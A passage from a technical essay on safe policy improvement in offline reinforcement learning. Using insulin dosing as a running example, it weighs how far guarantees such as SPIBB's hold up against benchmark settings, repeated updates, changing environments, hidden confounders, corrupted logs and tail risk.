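Several SPI methods beat ordinary learning even on mean performance, which is surprising because that is all ordinary learning is designed to maximize. Methods that lower the estimated value of poorly observed actions had the best averages, especially with a lot of data. In the worst 1% of runs, methods that limit departures from the baseline, such as SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB, generally did better. On the random MDPs, they led when data were scarce, and only DUIPI overtook them as the data grew. On Wet Chicken, ordinary learning's worst runs scored below the range of the graph.

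Laroche and colleagues used 100,000 runs on their grid to explain why this happens. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains only one or two examples of them, and ordinary learning relies on these as it would have relied on action C in the SPIBB example.

The same pattern appeared across 300 runs of a helicopter simulation that used neural networks. The ordinary learner was worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved the average even at a threshold of 1, and at thresholds of 8 or more it also improved the worst 10%. The proof for finite MDPs does not cover this task, because SPIBB's "counts" here were a rough measure of how many similar situations appeared in the data.

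SPIBB's advantage over ordinary learning depends on having a good baseline. When Laroche and colleagues used a baseline only a tenth of the way from random to optimal, ordinary learning beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs. Almost any change would have improved on that baseline, but SPIBB kept copying it when the dataset was small.

Both groups also chose each method's settings by trying many values in the environments they used for scoring. Results can depend heavily on these settings. RaMDP, one of the methods in the grid experiment, applies a penalty that lowers the reward for rarely seen actions. It did very well with a penalty setting of 0.003, but it ignored the goal at 0.004 and above and behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002 and below. A hospital could not find the right value this way without trying the policies on patients.

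### Thresholds used and thresholds proved

The benchmark results came from settings far from those at which the theorems are useful, so they do not show that the guarantee works. The table applies the published formulas to some of these settings, taking V_max as 1 where returns run from 0 to 1. The SPIBB figures leave out the predicted gain, which could not change the conclusion.

| Method and benchmark | Setting used | Loss permitted | Confidence | Possible returns |
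|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, five-by-five grid | N = 20 | about 128 | 95% | 0 to 1 |
| SPIBB, random MDPs | N = 10 | about 236 | 95% | 0 to 1 |
| SPIBB, Wet Chicken | N = 7 | about 4,300 | 95% | 0 to 80 |
| Repaired Soft-SPIBB, Wet Chicken | ε = 1, δ = 1 | 800 | 0% | 0 to 80 |

In the last row, the theorem guarantees only that the policy loses no more than 800 points with probability at least zero. For SPIBB on the random MDPs, a useful slack of 0.1 would require about 56 million visits to a state-action pair, but the experiment used 10. On Wet Chicken, the requirement was two million visits, and the experiment used 7.

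The approach that tests a candidate on held-back data has a similar gap. In Laroche and colleagues' comparison, it did best at δ = 0.9, which allows a 90% chance of accepting a policy that is too weak. Sharma and colleagues' bound is tighter than SPIBB's because it depends on how much of the state space the data cover well, not on the total number of states. But at N = 50, γ = 0.95 and 95% confidence, it still permits a loss of at least three times V_max. Rewards in their setting cannot be negative, so no policy can lose more than V_max.

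These experiments are therefore good evidence that copying the baseline where data are scarce prevents many disasters in small simulated worlds, but they give little support to the guarantees. The proof adds almost nothing to that evidence at these settings, and some of the best methods have no proof. In the benchmarks of Scholl and colleagues, the best of the SPIBB family on both measures was a version of Soft-SPIBB that limits increases in an action's probability but not decreases. It has no guarantee, and neither does the variant of SPIBB that Laroche and colleagues found usually safer than the proved one.

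The theorem correctly predicts that a higher threshold makes SPIBB more conservative, and a defender could argue that it also explains why the algorithm works, even if its numbers are pessimistic. But such an explanation gives users much less than a guarantee would. A user who relies on N = 10 because it worked on the random MDPs is assuming that their own problem resembles those MDPs, and δ does not measure the risk that it doesn't.

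### A test that kept to its error rate

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a guarantee because it reports a test run at the guaranteed error rate. The problem it studies is simpler than insulin dosing, since there is only one decision per person, whether or not to treat them.

The learner can also abstain. Abstaining scores the average value of the two options plus a small bonus. Suppose treatment is worth 0.6 to someone and no treatment is worth 0.5. With a bonus of 0.01, abstaining scores 0.56, so treating is better. With a bonus of 0.1, abstaining scores 0.65 and beats both options. The learner can only estimate these values, so it finds the policy that looks best and a set of others that look almost as good. It can abstain only where at least one of these others disagrees with the best-looking policy. The baseline decides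 every case in which the learner abstains.

They repeat this with five bonuses, from 0 to 0.2. A larger bonus makes the policy abstain more and stay closer to the baseline. They then test each policy in turn on held-back data, and the method returns the first one whose estimated gain over the baseline has a lower confidence bound above zero. To allow for the five tests, each uses an error rate of δ/5, which is 1% when δ is 5%.

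In the experiments, the computer generated people with five characteristics. The treatment helped those for whom two of the characteristics added up to more than 1 and harmed the rest. Sawarni and colleagues varied the noise, the sample size (from 200 to 5,000 people) and how far the baseline fell short of the best policy. They compared their method with two versions of the test by Thomas and colleagues, and with a simpler rival that takes the best-looking policy and gives it a single test. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, their method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as promised. (The main text gives 100 repetitions per setting and the appendix 500.)

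With 500 people or fewer, the simpler rival did better than the other methods. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method found improvements most often and gained the most from them. The rival's success with small samples doesn't count against guarantees of this kind, since its candidate has to pass the same sort of test. It may have succeeded partly because one test at 5% is easier to pass than a test at 1%.

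These results address the worry about methods that always return the baseline, because they include the rate of improvements as well as the rate of mistakes. But the setting is easy. The probability of treatment was always between 0.1 and 0.9, and the experimenters knew it exactly, so no person's result could receive a weight above 10. Weights can grow much larger when an episode contains many decisions. The confidence bound also treats the estimated gain as normally distributed, which is a better approximation for larger samples. The people were simulated, so the population in the logs was certain to match the one used to score the policy.

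Researchers have proposed the same kind of check for practical systems. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes keeping the current driving policy until the lower confidence bound on a candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. *InvEvolve* (2026) screens inventory policies evolved with large language models by replaying them and allowing a margin for the worst assumed mismatch between the replay and actual use. Evidence from actual use is harder to find. Laroche, Scholl and Sawarni, each with colleagues, tested their policies in simulations, and Sharma and colleagues used simulations and hospital records. None of their papers reports a deployment. Sharma and colleagues mention that a hospital could evaluate a policy in a silent trial, in which nobody acts on the program's recommendations. Such a trial would show how often the program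 disagrees with the doctors on new patients, but not what would have happened if they had followed it.

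## What does "with high probability" leave uncovered?

In simulation, the test by Sawarni and colleagues returned a worse policy no more often than its guarantee allowed. Premise 1 also requires that the guarantee hold for the patients the new policy will affect, and that the people who rely on it interpret the 5% correctly.

### One dataset, every patient

Suppose a manufacturer pools the logs of 10,000 insulin controllers, learns one new dosing rule from them with δ = 0.05, and installs it on all 10,000. Because δ is a probability over datasets, there is a chance of up to 5% that the logs were misleading and the rule is worse than the guarantee permits. If so, all 10,000 controllers, rather than about 500 of them, run the worse rule until somebody replaces it.

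The manufacturer could instead learn a separate rule for each patient from that patient's own logs. Up to 5% of the rules, or about 500, might then fall short of the baseline. The expected number of controllers with a bad rule is at most 500 in both cases, but doctors can help 500 patients more easily than 10,000.

Once the data have been collected and the rule is fixed, the rule either is or is not worse than the baseline. Thomas and colleagues point out that when they call a policy safe, they are describing their confidence given the data, not a property of the policy. A passing test result does not distinguish a bad rule from a good one, so the manufacturer has to monitor how patients do after the release.

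*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits expected risk, which averages harm over datasets as well as episodes. Suppose a user wants harm in no more than 5% of episodes. A high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.05 ensures that the policy meets that limit for at least 95% of datasets, but it doesn't limit harm for the rest. If a method produces a harmless policy for half of all datasets and a policy that does harm in 10% of episodes for the other half, its expected risk is 5%. That satisfies the limit on expected risk but fails the high-probability guarantee, because the policy exceeds the user's limit for half of all datasets when the guarantee allows at most 5%.

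### How nearly half the accepted updates can be worse

Even at δ = 0.05, more than 5% of the updates that pass the test can be bad. Suppose a hospital tests 100 candidate policies, each on its own data and with no slack. Most ideas for improving a well-tuned system don't work, so only 10 are better than the baseline.

| Candidates | Number | Chance of passing | Expected number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
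| Better than the baseline | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Slightly worse | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |

The hospital adopts 9.5 policies on average, and 4.5 of them, about 47%, are worse than what it had. The guarantee still holds, because the test approved a worse policy in only 4.5 of 100 cases. In 90.5 cases it refused to approve a policy, and a refusal counts as a success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies this kind of guarantee to training language models, makes the convention explicit by defining "No Solution Found" as safe.

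The share of accepted updates that are bad depends on how many candidates were good to begin with and how often the test accepts a good one. With the same δ, if 60 of the 100 candidates were better, the hospital would accept 30 good policies and 2 bad ones, so only about 6% of the accepted policies would be worse.

The 47% comes from an example unfavourable to the test. Only candidates just below the baseline pass as often as 5% of the time, and much worse ones pass less often. Thomas and colleagues' method never wrongly declared a policy safe in their grid and advertising experiments, and it did so less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car. If the table used 0.6% instead of 5%, about 10% of the accepted policies would be worse than the baseline.

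The size of the errors matters too. If each better policy cuts the time a patient spends outside the target range by an hour a day, and each worse one adds ten minutes, the accepted updates still cut that time by about 27 minutes a day on average. A hospital could reasonably go on updating under those conditions, but it could not truthfully tell its patients that 95% of its approved changes were improvements.

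### Twenty updates in a row

Few organizations would update a policy only once. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day to keep up with change. Repeated updates also improve learning, because each improved policy produces logs from better parts of the range of possible policies. In Mountain Car tests using the less cautious t-test or bootstrap, with returns scaled from 0 to 1, a single update from 200 trajectories led to an average return of about 0.6. Repeated updates over the same number of trajectories raised it to between 0.7 and 0.86.

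But each update is another chance to fail. If twenty updates fail independently, each with probability 0.05, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Thomas and colleagues originally printed a much better figure. According to their paper, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ, which would be 10% however many rounds there were. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, or 1 if kδ is larger. For twenty rounds at 5%, the corrected limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. The 64% depends on independence, and rounds that share training data are not independent. Thomas writes that it "remains to be shown" whether the formula behind the 64% holds for them. (δ also leaves out mistakes in the mathematics, such as the one in the original proof for Soft-SPIBB.)

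Both figures are upper limits. At the 0.6% error rate from Mountain Car, twenty independent updates would produce at least one failure only about 11% of the time. Those experiments used a version of the algorithm that reuses old test data in later tests. This saves data, but the results of earlier tests influence which policies are tested later, so those policies are not independent of the data used to test them. Even with the capped bound, the strict guarantee covers this version only up to its first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting error to be small compared with the caution built into the capped bound, and their low error rates support this expectation.

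The slack ζ can accumulate even if no test ever fails. Suppose ζ is half an hour a day and the hospital compares each new policy with the one before it. If the original controller leaves the patient outside the target range for 6 hours a day, the first update may do so for 6.5 hours, the second for 7, and the twentieth for 16. The total loss can therefore reach 20ζ even though each update loses no more than ζ. A chain of clinical trials can drift in the same way when each new drug only has to come close to the last one. If the hospital instead compares every new policy with the original controller, the limit stays at 6.5 hours however many updates it makes.

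A fixed reference does not stop the chance of failure from accumulating across updates. The usual remedy is to divide δ among the updates. With twenty updates, each gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any failure is at most 5%, whether or not the failures are independent. This moderately increases the data needed. In the capped bound, δ appears only as ln(2/δ), which rises from about 3.7 to 6.7, so each test needs about 1.8 times as much data for the same margin. For SPIBB on Wet Chicken, the requirement of two million visits rises by about 12%.

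If the number of updates is unknown, the first can get δ/2, the next δ/4, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. The twentieth test then needs nearly five times as much data as a single test at 5%. Dividing δ also works only if each test is valid by itself, which requires test data that played no part in choosing the candidate. An organization that updates every day will seldom have enough of this data.

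Using a fixed reference also has drawbacks. The original controller no longer runs, so the hospital has to estimate its performance from old logs, which may be out of date, or by reweighting new logs, which gives noisier estimates as the newer policies differ more from the original. A fixed reference also lets the hospital lose earlier gains. If ten updates have reduced the time outside the range to 2 hours, an eleventh that raises it to 6.4 still passes. Thomas and colleagues guard against this by accepting a policy only if its predicted performance beats that of every policy accepted so far, but that prediction has no error bound. The hospital could add a second test against the current policy, but it would then have to divide δ again.

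### An environment that changes

Everything so far assumes that a dose has the same effect next month as it had in the logs. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where the effect changes. One of its examples is a patient whose sensitivity to insulin changes over time.

They first show that even a small change can matter a great deal. If the probabilities of the next states shift by a total of ε between one episode and the next, and rewards lie between −R and R, then the performance of a policy can change by as much as

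γ·R·ε / (1 − γ)²

per episode, with a further term if the rewards change as well. With γ = 0.95, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 3.8. Performance can only lie between −20 and 20, so eleven such episodes would be enough to take a policy from the best possible score to the worst. That is an extreme case, but Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the performance does change by the full amount.

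They therefore assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, which they can forecast. For each past episode, their method uses importance weighting to estimate the reward the candidate would have received. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to a future episode. To measure the forecast's uncertainty, it randomly flips the signs of the estimates' deviations from the curve, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. It does the same for the baseline, whose future performance is also unknown. The candidate replaces the baseline only if the low end of its forecast is above the high end of the baseline's.

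One of their experiments simulated a recommender system for a user whose interests change with the seasons. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the chosen policy was worse than the baseline. The target was at most 5%.

| Speed of change | No safety test | Test that assumes no change | Test on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 37.6% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 15.3% | 6.4% |
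| 3 | 38.6% | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The ordinary test did worst at the slowest of the three speeds of change. Fast change scatters the estimates so much that the test rarely allows an update, and the baseline stays in place. Under slow change, the estimates look steady while the old data become misleading. Chandak and colleagues call the belief that slow change is harmless a "popular misconception".

The forecasting method also improved on the baseline by more than the ordinary test did whenever there was change. At speed 1, its average improvement was 0.28, compared with 0.12. With no change, it gained less (0.62 compared with 0.85) because it prepares for a trend that isn't there. Its error rate slightly exceeded the 5% target at the two higher speeds, and the theorem behind the method guarantees the target rate only as the number of episodes grows without limit.

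The method requires that changes come from outside the treatment and that performance not jump. An infection can cause a jump by changing a patient's response to insulin overnight. The treatment can also cause changes. For example, a patient who learns that the new controller copes well with large meals may start eating larger ones, and the old controller's logs contain no sign of this. A later paper by Chandak, Thomas and other colleagues, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-stationary Environments* (2022), addresses changes caused by the actions themselves.

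### Causes missing from the logs

Suppose the patient exercises on half of all days (an invented figure) and can override the controller to lower the dose before exercise. The logs record the dose and the glucose readings but not the exercise.

| Kind of day | Hours outside range, usual dose | Hours outside range, lower dose | How often the patient lowers the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 5 | 2 | 90% |
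| Rest | 4 | 8 | 10% |

In the logs, days with the lower dose average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 hours outside the range, and days with the usual dose average 4.1. The patient's current practice averages 3.35. A learner trained only on the logs will estimate that lowering the dose every day would reduce the average to 2.6 hours, but it would raise it to 5. Exercise is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome.

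Held-back data don't protect against a hidden confounder, because they omit it too. More logs only make the learner more certain of the wrong estimate. Kallus and Zhou (2018) explain in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that nobody can tell from the data whether a hidden confounder exists, because the data never include what would have happened under the treatment a person didn't get.

The main example is hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies suggested that it protected women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. A large American research programme then ran an observational study and a randomized trial side by side. In the observational study, the therapy appeared to reduce heart disease by 40–50%. In the trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease was dangerously high among the women who received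 it. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

Kallus and Zhou respond by assuming a limit on the hidden influence. The logs give the odds of each treatment for a person with a given record. The true odds also depend on the hidden cause, and the assumption is that they differ from the recorded odds by a factor of at most Γ (gamma). When Γ = 1, there is no hidden influence. If W is 1 divided by the recorded probability of the treatment, each outcome's weight can then lie anywhere between

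1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ·(W − 1)

The method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline across all weights in this range. In the insulin example, the patient lowers the dose on half of all days, so W = 2. The true odds are 9 to 1 on exercise days and 1 to 9 on rest days, so the correct Γ is 9. With Γ = 9, the worst-case average for always giving the lower dose is exactly 5 hours, and the method rejects that policy. With Γ = 2, the worst case is about 3.1 hours, which still looks better than the current 3.35, so the method makes the same mistake as before. Any Γ below about 2.6 gives the wrong answer. The logs don't show which value is right, so somebody who knows the patient has to judge how strong the hidden influence could be.

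A large Γ protects against more hidden confounding but leaves fewer policies that can beat the baseline. Kallus and Zhou report that their method could still improve on the baseline in a partly simulated case study of hormone therapy, where ordinary learning did harm. They also point out that uncertainty from hidden confounding does not vanish as data accumulate. δ therefore does not cover it, because δ accounts only for sampling error.

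Long sequences of decisions make the problem worse. If a hidden cause can make the likelihood ratio wrong by a factor of 1.5 at each of thirty daily decisions, the weight can be wrong by a factor of about 190,000, and the worst-case bound becomes too wide to be useful. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that hidden causes often affect mainly one decision in the sequence, and they derive worst-case bounds on that assumption. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children, some conclusions drawn without accounting for hidden causes held up under these bounds and others did not. Later work includes *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for processes with no fixed end, and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under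 Unobserved Confounding* (2025).

The surest remedy is to generate the logs by having the controller pick each dose at random, with known probabilities and no overrides. No hidden cause can then influence the choice. A manufacturer may be able to do this for small variations in dose, but a hospital cannot do it for the twenty years of doctors' decisions it wants to learn from.

### An old policy known only from its actions

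Such a hospital also doesn't know how likely its doctors were to choose each treatment, but both main ways of producing the guarantee use those probabilities. SPIBB copies them where data are scarce, and the held-back test divides by them. If the old policy gave a dose with probability 0.5 and the hospital estimates 0.4, a candidate that gives it with probability 0.8 gets a ratio of 2 instead of 1.6. Over three meals, the ratios multiply to a weight of 8 instead of about 4.1.

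Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, show what happens to the SPIBB guarantee when the baseline is an estimate from the same logs. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ allows for errors in the estimate. The permitted loss grows by

2·R_max / (1 − γ) × √( (3·|S|·|A| + 4·ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step and n is the number of trajectories. No setting of the algorithm can remove this extra term. If one could, Simão and colleagues remark, a user could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect an improvement on that policy.

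The experiments included random MDPs with 50 states and four actions, in which returns lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, δ′ = 0.025 and 2,000 trajectories, the largest number used, the theorem permits an extra loss of about 16, so it is again far too loose to protect anybody at this scale. Reducing the permitted loss to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories.

The experiments are more encouraging. On the random MDPs, SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimated baseline than with the true one, though its bad runs were worse when there were few trajectories. The helicopter simulation was harder because a neural network had to learn to imitate the baseline. Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of each size and counted how often the new policy beat the true baseline's average.

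| Method and baseline | 3,000 steps of data | 10,000 steps of data |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, imitation | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB, imitation | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary learner | 0.1% | 7.6% |

With the smaller datasets, the estimated baseline earned an average return of 1.47, compared with 2.27 for the real baseline. With 10,000 steps of data, its return rose only to 1.88, but SPIBB had enough evidence to depart from it and usually outperformed the real baseline. An estimated baseline therefore does the most damage when data are scarce, because the estimate is then at its worst and SPIBB relies on it most. Deferring to the doctor in such cases, as Sharma and colleagues do, avoids the problem because the doctor is the real baseline.

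### Damaged records

The proofs also assume that every record in the logs is genuine and correct. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, examine what happens when some are not. (Seldonian algorithms return a solution only if the data show, with high confidence, that it meets a constraint the user has set.) Ozisik and Thomas mention an earlier project on sepsis treatment that took its data from doctors' handwritten notes. In a busy intensive-care unit, such notes can be missing, hard to read, or contain errors as serious as the wrong drug or the wrong patient's name.

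Ozisik and Thomas find that, for several existing methods, a single corrupted record can severely break the guarantee. This worst-case result assumes the most damaging error possible. Ordinary mistakes will usually do less harm, but δ doesn't cover them either, because it accounts only for chance variation in correct records.

The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, suggested telling casual readers that a mathematical guarantee cannot replace a field's own safety requirements. Its example was diabetes treatment, which would still need medical oversight.

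Ozisik and Thomas propose a more robust algorithm that keeps its guarantee as long as the number of corrupted records stays below a known limit. A hospital would have to find that limit, perhaps by checking a sample of its records against the original charts. The sample gives only an estimate, so the chance that it is too low has to be added to δ.

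## Does a better average protect against rare and individual harm?

If the logs are correct, the patients don't change and the statistical test gives the right result, then Premise 1 holds and the new policy has a better average than the baseline. Premise 2, that the average is the right thing to compare, can still be false.

Suppose a hospital scores each patient's first month on an insulin controller by the percentage of hours their blood sugar stays in the target range, but gives a score of 0 if the patient is hospitalized for low blood sugar. In this invented example, each controller produces only two different scores.

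| Controller | Ordinary month | Severe event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70, in 99% of months | 0, in 1% of months | 69.3 |
| Candidate | 75, in 97% of months | 0, in 3% of months | 72.75 |

The candidate averages 3.45 points more than the baseline, so it satisfies the SPI inequality even with zero slack. It also triples the number of severe events. Given enough data, any test that compares averages will accept it.

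The candidate controller may pass the test before anyone notices the severe events. If 100 patients try each controller, the standard error of the difference in averages is about 1.5 points, so a gain of 3.45 points passes a test at the 5% level. On average, the baseline group will have one severe event and the candidate group will have three. With numbers this small, there is more than a one-in-five chance that the candidate group will have no more events than the baseline group.

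### The price of a severe event

Even if 0 is too high a score for a month that ends in hospital, the candidate keeps the higher average unless the score is −172.5 or lower. If the event scores x, the baseline averages 69.3 + 0.01x and the candidate 72.75 + 0.03x. For every 100 patients, the candidate gains 345 points before the events are scored and causes two extra events, so each extra event has to cancel 172.5 points. A hospital that scores the event at −100, which it may believe is strict, will still accept the candidate.

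The reply is right that averaging is not a mistake in itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if to maximize the average of some score. That score can reflect any degree of dislike for severe events. But somebody has to find it, and the guarantee protects patients from severe events only as well as the score accounts for them. The user has to say how many points of ordinary blood-sugar control are worth one stay in hospital, even though one attraction of SPI was that the user didn't have to say how much harm was acceptable.

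Large penalties also require more data. In the SPIBB bound, the number of visits needed for a given slack grows with the square of V_max. If the hospital scores the event at −1,000, V_max can rise from 100 to 1,000, which multiplies the required visits by 100.

### The average of the worst months

The hospital could instead compare the worst months using *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. The baseline's worst 5% of months are the 1% with a severe event and 4% that score 70, so their average is 0.8 × 70 = 56. The candidate's worst 5% are the 3% with a severe event and 2% that score 75, so their average is 0.4 × 75 = 30.

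| Statistic | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all months | 69.3 | 72.75 |
| Average of the worst 50% | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 63 | 52.5 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 56 | 30 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% quantile | 70 | 75 |
| 2% quantile | 70 | 0 |

CVaR favours the baseline for any α between 1% and 31%. Above 31%, the candidate's better ordinary months outweigh its extra events. At 1% or below, the two controllers tie because every month in the tail is a severe one. The 5% quantile, the score that separates the worst 5% of months from the rest, favours the candidate because its events affect only 3% of months. A user who switches from the average to a tail measure therefore still has to choose a percentage, and a poor choice can again hide the candidate's extra events.

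*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard algorithms that learn by trial and error in simulated navigation tasks. The algorithms worked under a cap of 25 on the average cost per episode. Cost counts contact with hazards and similar violations. When each finished policy was run for 100 episodes, its ten highest-cost episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cap.

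This is weaker evidence against averages than it first appears, because in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task the average cost was also over the cap, so a check on the average would have caught them. The exception had an average cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139, but it scored only 2.9 on a task where the best policies scored about 25. None of these algorithms was an SPI method.

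Tetteh and Fleming also tried to bring the tail under the cap. On the navigation tasks with dense hazards, stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero, yet the tail stayed far above the cap. On two simulated locomotion tasks, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit, several methods controlled the tail and kept the return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Current methods may therefore be unable to meet an absolute limit on the tail. A limit set at the baseline's CVaR is always attainable, because the baseline meets it, and a user could add it to the usual requirement on the average.

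### Worst runs and worst episodes

Papers on SPI report a figure called "1%-CVaR". In Scholl and colleagues' results, it is the average score over the worst 1% of runs, where each run's score is the *expected* return of the policy it produced. Because that score averages over a policy's outcomes, it can hide rare bad ones.

If all 10,000 datasets led to the candidate controller, every run, including the worst 1%, would score 72.75. The published figure for the method's worst runs would then be 3.45 points above the baseline, even though the worst 1% of patients' months score 0 and severe events have tripled.

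A high 1%-CVaR over runs is good evidence that a method seldom learns a policy with a poor average, which is the kind of failure δ concerns. It does not measure how a hospital's unluckiest patients would fare. The same is true of the benchmark results described earlier for the worst runs of SPIBB and its rivals.

### Bounding the tail from logs

It is possible to get a guarantee about the worst episodes from logged data. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, do it by estimating the whole distribution of returns. For any value v, they estimate the probability that the candidate's return is v or less:

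estimated probability = (1/n) × sum of the weights of all logged episodes with return ≤ v

The weights are the likelihood ratios from the held-back test. In place of the weighted returns, the method averages weighted counts.

Next, they choose several values of v and compute a confidence interval for the probability of a return of v or less at each one, dividing δ among the intervals. This probability never falls as v rises, so the intervals also limit the distribution between the chosen values. Together they form a band that contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. To find a lower bound on the average, a quantile or the CVaR, they compute the smallest value that statistic can take for any distribution within the band.

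Suppose we know from the band only that at most 4% of months score 50 or less. In the worst distribution that fits, 4% of months score 0 and the rest score just over 50. The average is then at least 48, and the average of the worst 5% is at least 0.2 × 50 = 10. Both bounds come from the same band, so they hold at the same time without dividing δ further.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a recommender system and a grid world. Their bounds on the average were competitive with the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues, which is designed only for averages. Bounds on the variance and CVaR needed more data than bounds on the median, because the variance and CVaR depend heavily on rare returns. A bootstrap version gave much tighter bounds but no guarantee.

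The extra data needed can be considerable. If patients used a new controller, 299 months without a severe event would be enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of months have one. If the hospital has only logs from a different controller, it has to use weighted counts. Suppose these counts have the same spread and cap as the weighted returns in the earlier example (0.9 and 5). With 760 test episodes, the two subtractions in the capped bound come to 0.146. Even if the weighted logs contained no severe event, the hospital could conclude only that events occur in fewer than about 15% of months. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 68,000 test episodes.

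In practice the spread would probably be larger, because a month contains about 90 mealtime doses and the variance of these estimates grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Like the held-back test, the method depends on known action probabilities and enough variety in the logged doses.

Bounds on the tail are also sensitive to changes in the environment. If a change could raise the probability at any v by up to two percentage points, Chandak and colleagues widen the band by that amount. In the example above, 6% of months could then score 0. The bound on the average falls only from 48 to 47, but the bound on the worst 5% falls from 10 to 0. They evaluate policies already chosen, and leave using these bounds to learn better policies for future work.

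### Who would have been spared

Two controllers can have the same average and the same tail but put different people in hospital. Suppose each had severe events in 1% of months. If the same patients would suffer under both, switching harms nobody. If different patients would suffer, switching spares 1% of patients but puts another 1%, who would have been fine, in hospital. Every statistic of the returns is the same in both cases.

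In the running example, the rates are 1% and 3%, and the harm depends on how far the two groups overlap.

| What would happen to the patient | Full overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Event under both controllers | 1% | 0% |
| Event only under the baseline | 0% | 1% |
| Event only under the candidate | 2% | 3% |
| Event under neither | 97% | 96% |

Between 2% and 3% of patients therefore suffer an event they would have avoided under the baseline. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this share the *fraction negatively affected*. He proves that outcome data generally cannot determine it, even with infinitely many patients in a perfect randomized trial, because each patient's outcome is known under only one controller. Testing both controllers on the same patient in different months helps only if whatever makes that patient vulnerable stays the same.

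What data can provide is a range. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of avoiding the event under the baseline and the candidate, for patients with a given medical record. The fraction negatively affected lies between

average of max(p₀ − p₁, 0) and average of min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

where both averages run over patients' records. If the records contain nothing useful, p₀ = 0.99 and p₁ = 0.97, and the range is again 2% to 3%. Better records can narrow it. Suppose a tenth of patients skip breakfast, and that all the baseline's events happen to them and all the candidate's events happen to the others. No patient could then suffer under both controllers, so the fraction is exactly 3%. If all the events under either controller happen to those who skip breakfast, the range stays at 2% to 3%. Kallus shows that the answer is exact only when, for almost every kind of record, the two policies choose the same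 treatment or the outcome is certain under one of them.

The range can be much wider when bad outcomes are common. Kallus gives the example of two versions of a website that each get half of their users to click. The new version may change nobody's behavior, or it may make half of the users stop clicking and the other half start. An SPI test with no slack would accept the new version in both cases.

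### Counting harm separately from benefit

Some researchers want the objective to account for this kind of harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while 10% of the patients who receive treatment 2 die from it and would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

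They define the harm of an action as the average shortfall in utility compared with a default action, counting only the cases where the person ends up worse off. Benefit is the average surplus in the other cases. The default can be a whole policy, such as standard clinical practice, so an SPI baseline can serve. They prove that

average utility of the action − average utility of the default = benefit − harm

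A harm-averse decision-maker gives the harm term extra weight. In the severe-event example, with the return as the utility, the benefit is 4.85 and the harm 1.4 if the two groups of patients overlap fully. If they don't overlap, the figures are 5.55 and 2.1. The logs don't show which case is true, and an SPI test measures only the difference, which is 3.45 either way. If the hospital counts harm three times as heavily as benefit, the candidate is worth adopting if the groups overlap fully (4.85 − 4.2 = 0.65) but not if they don't overlap (5.55 − 6.3 = −0.75).

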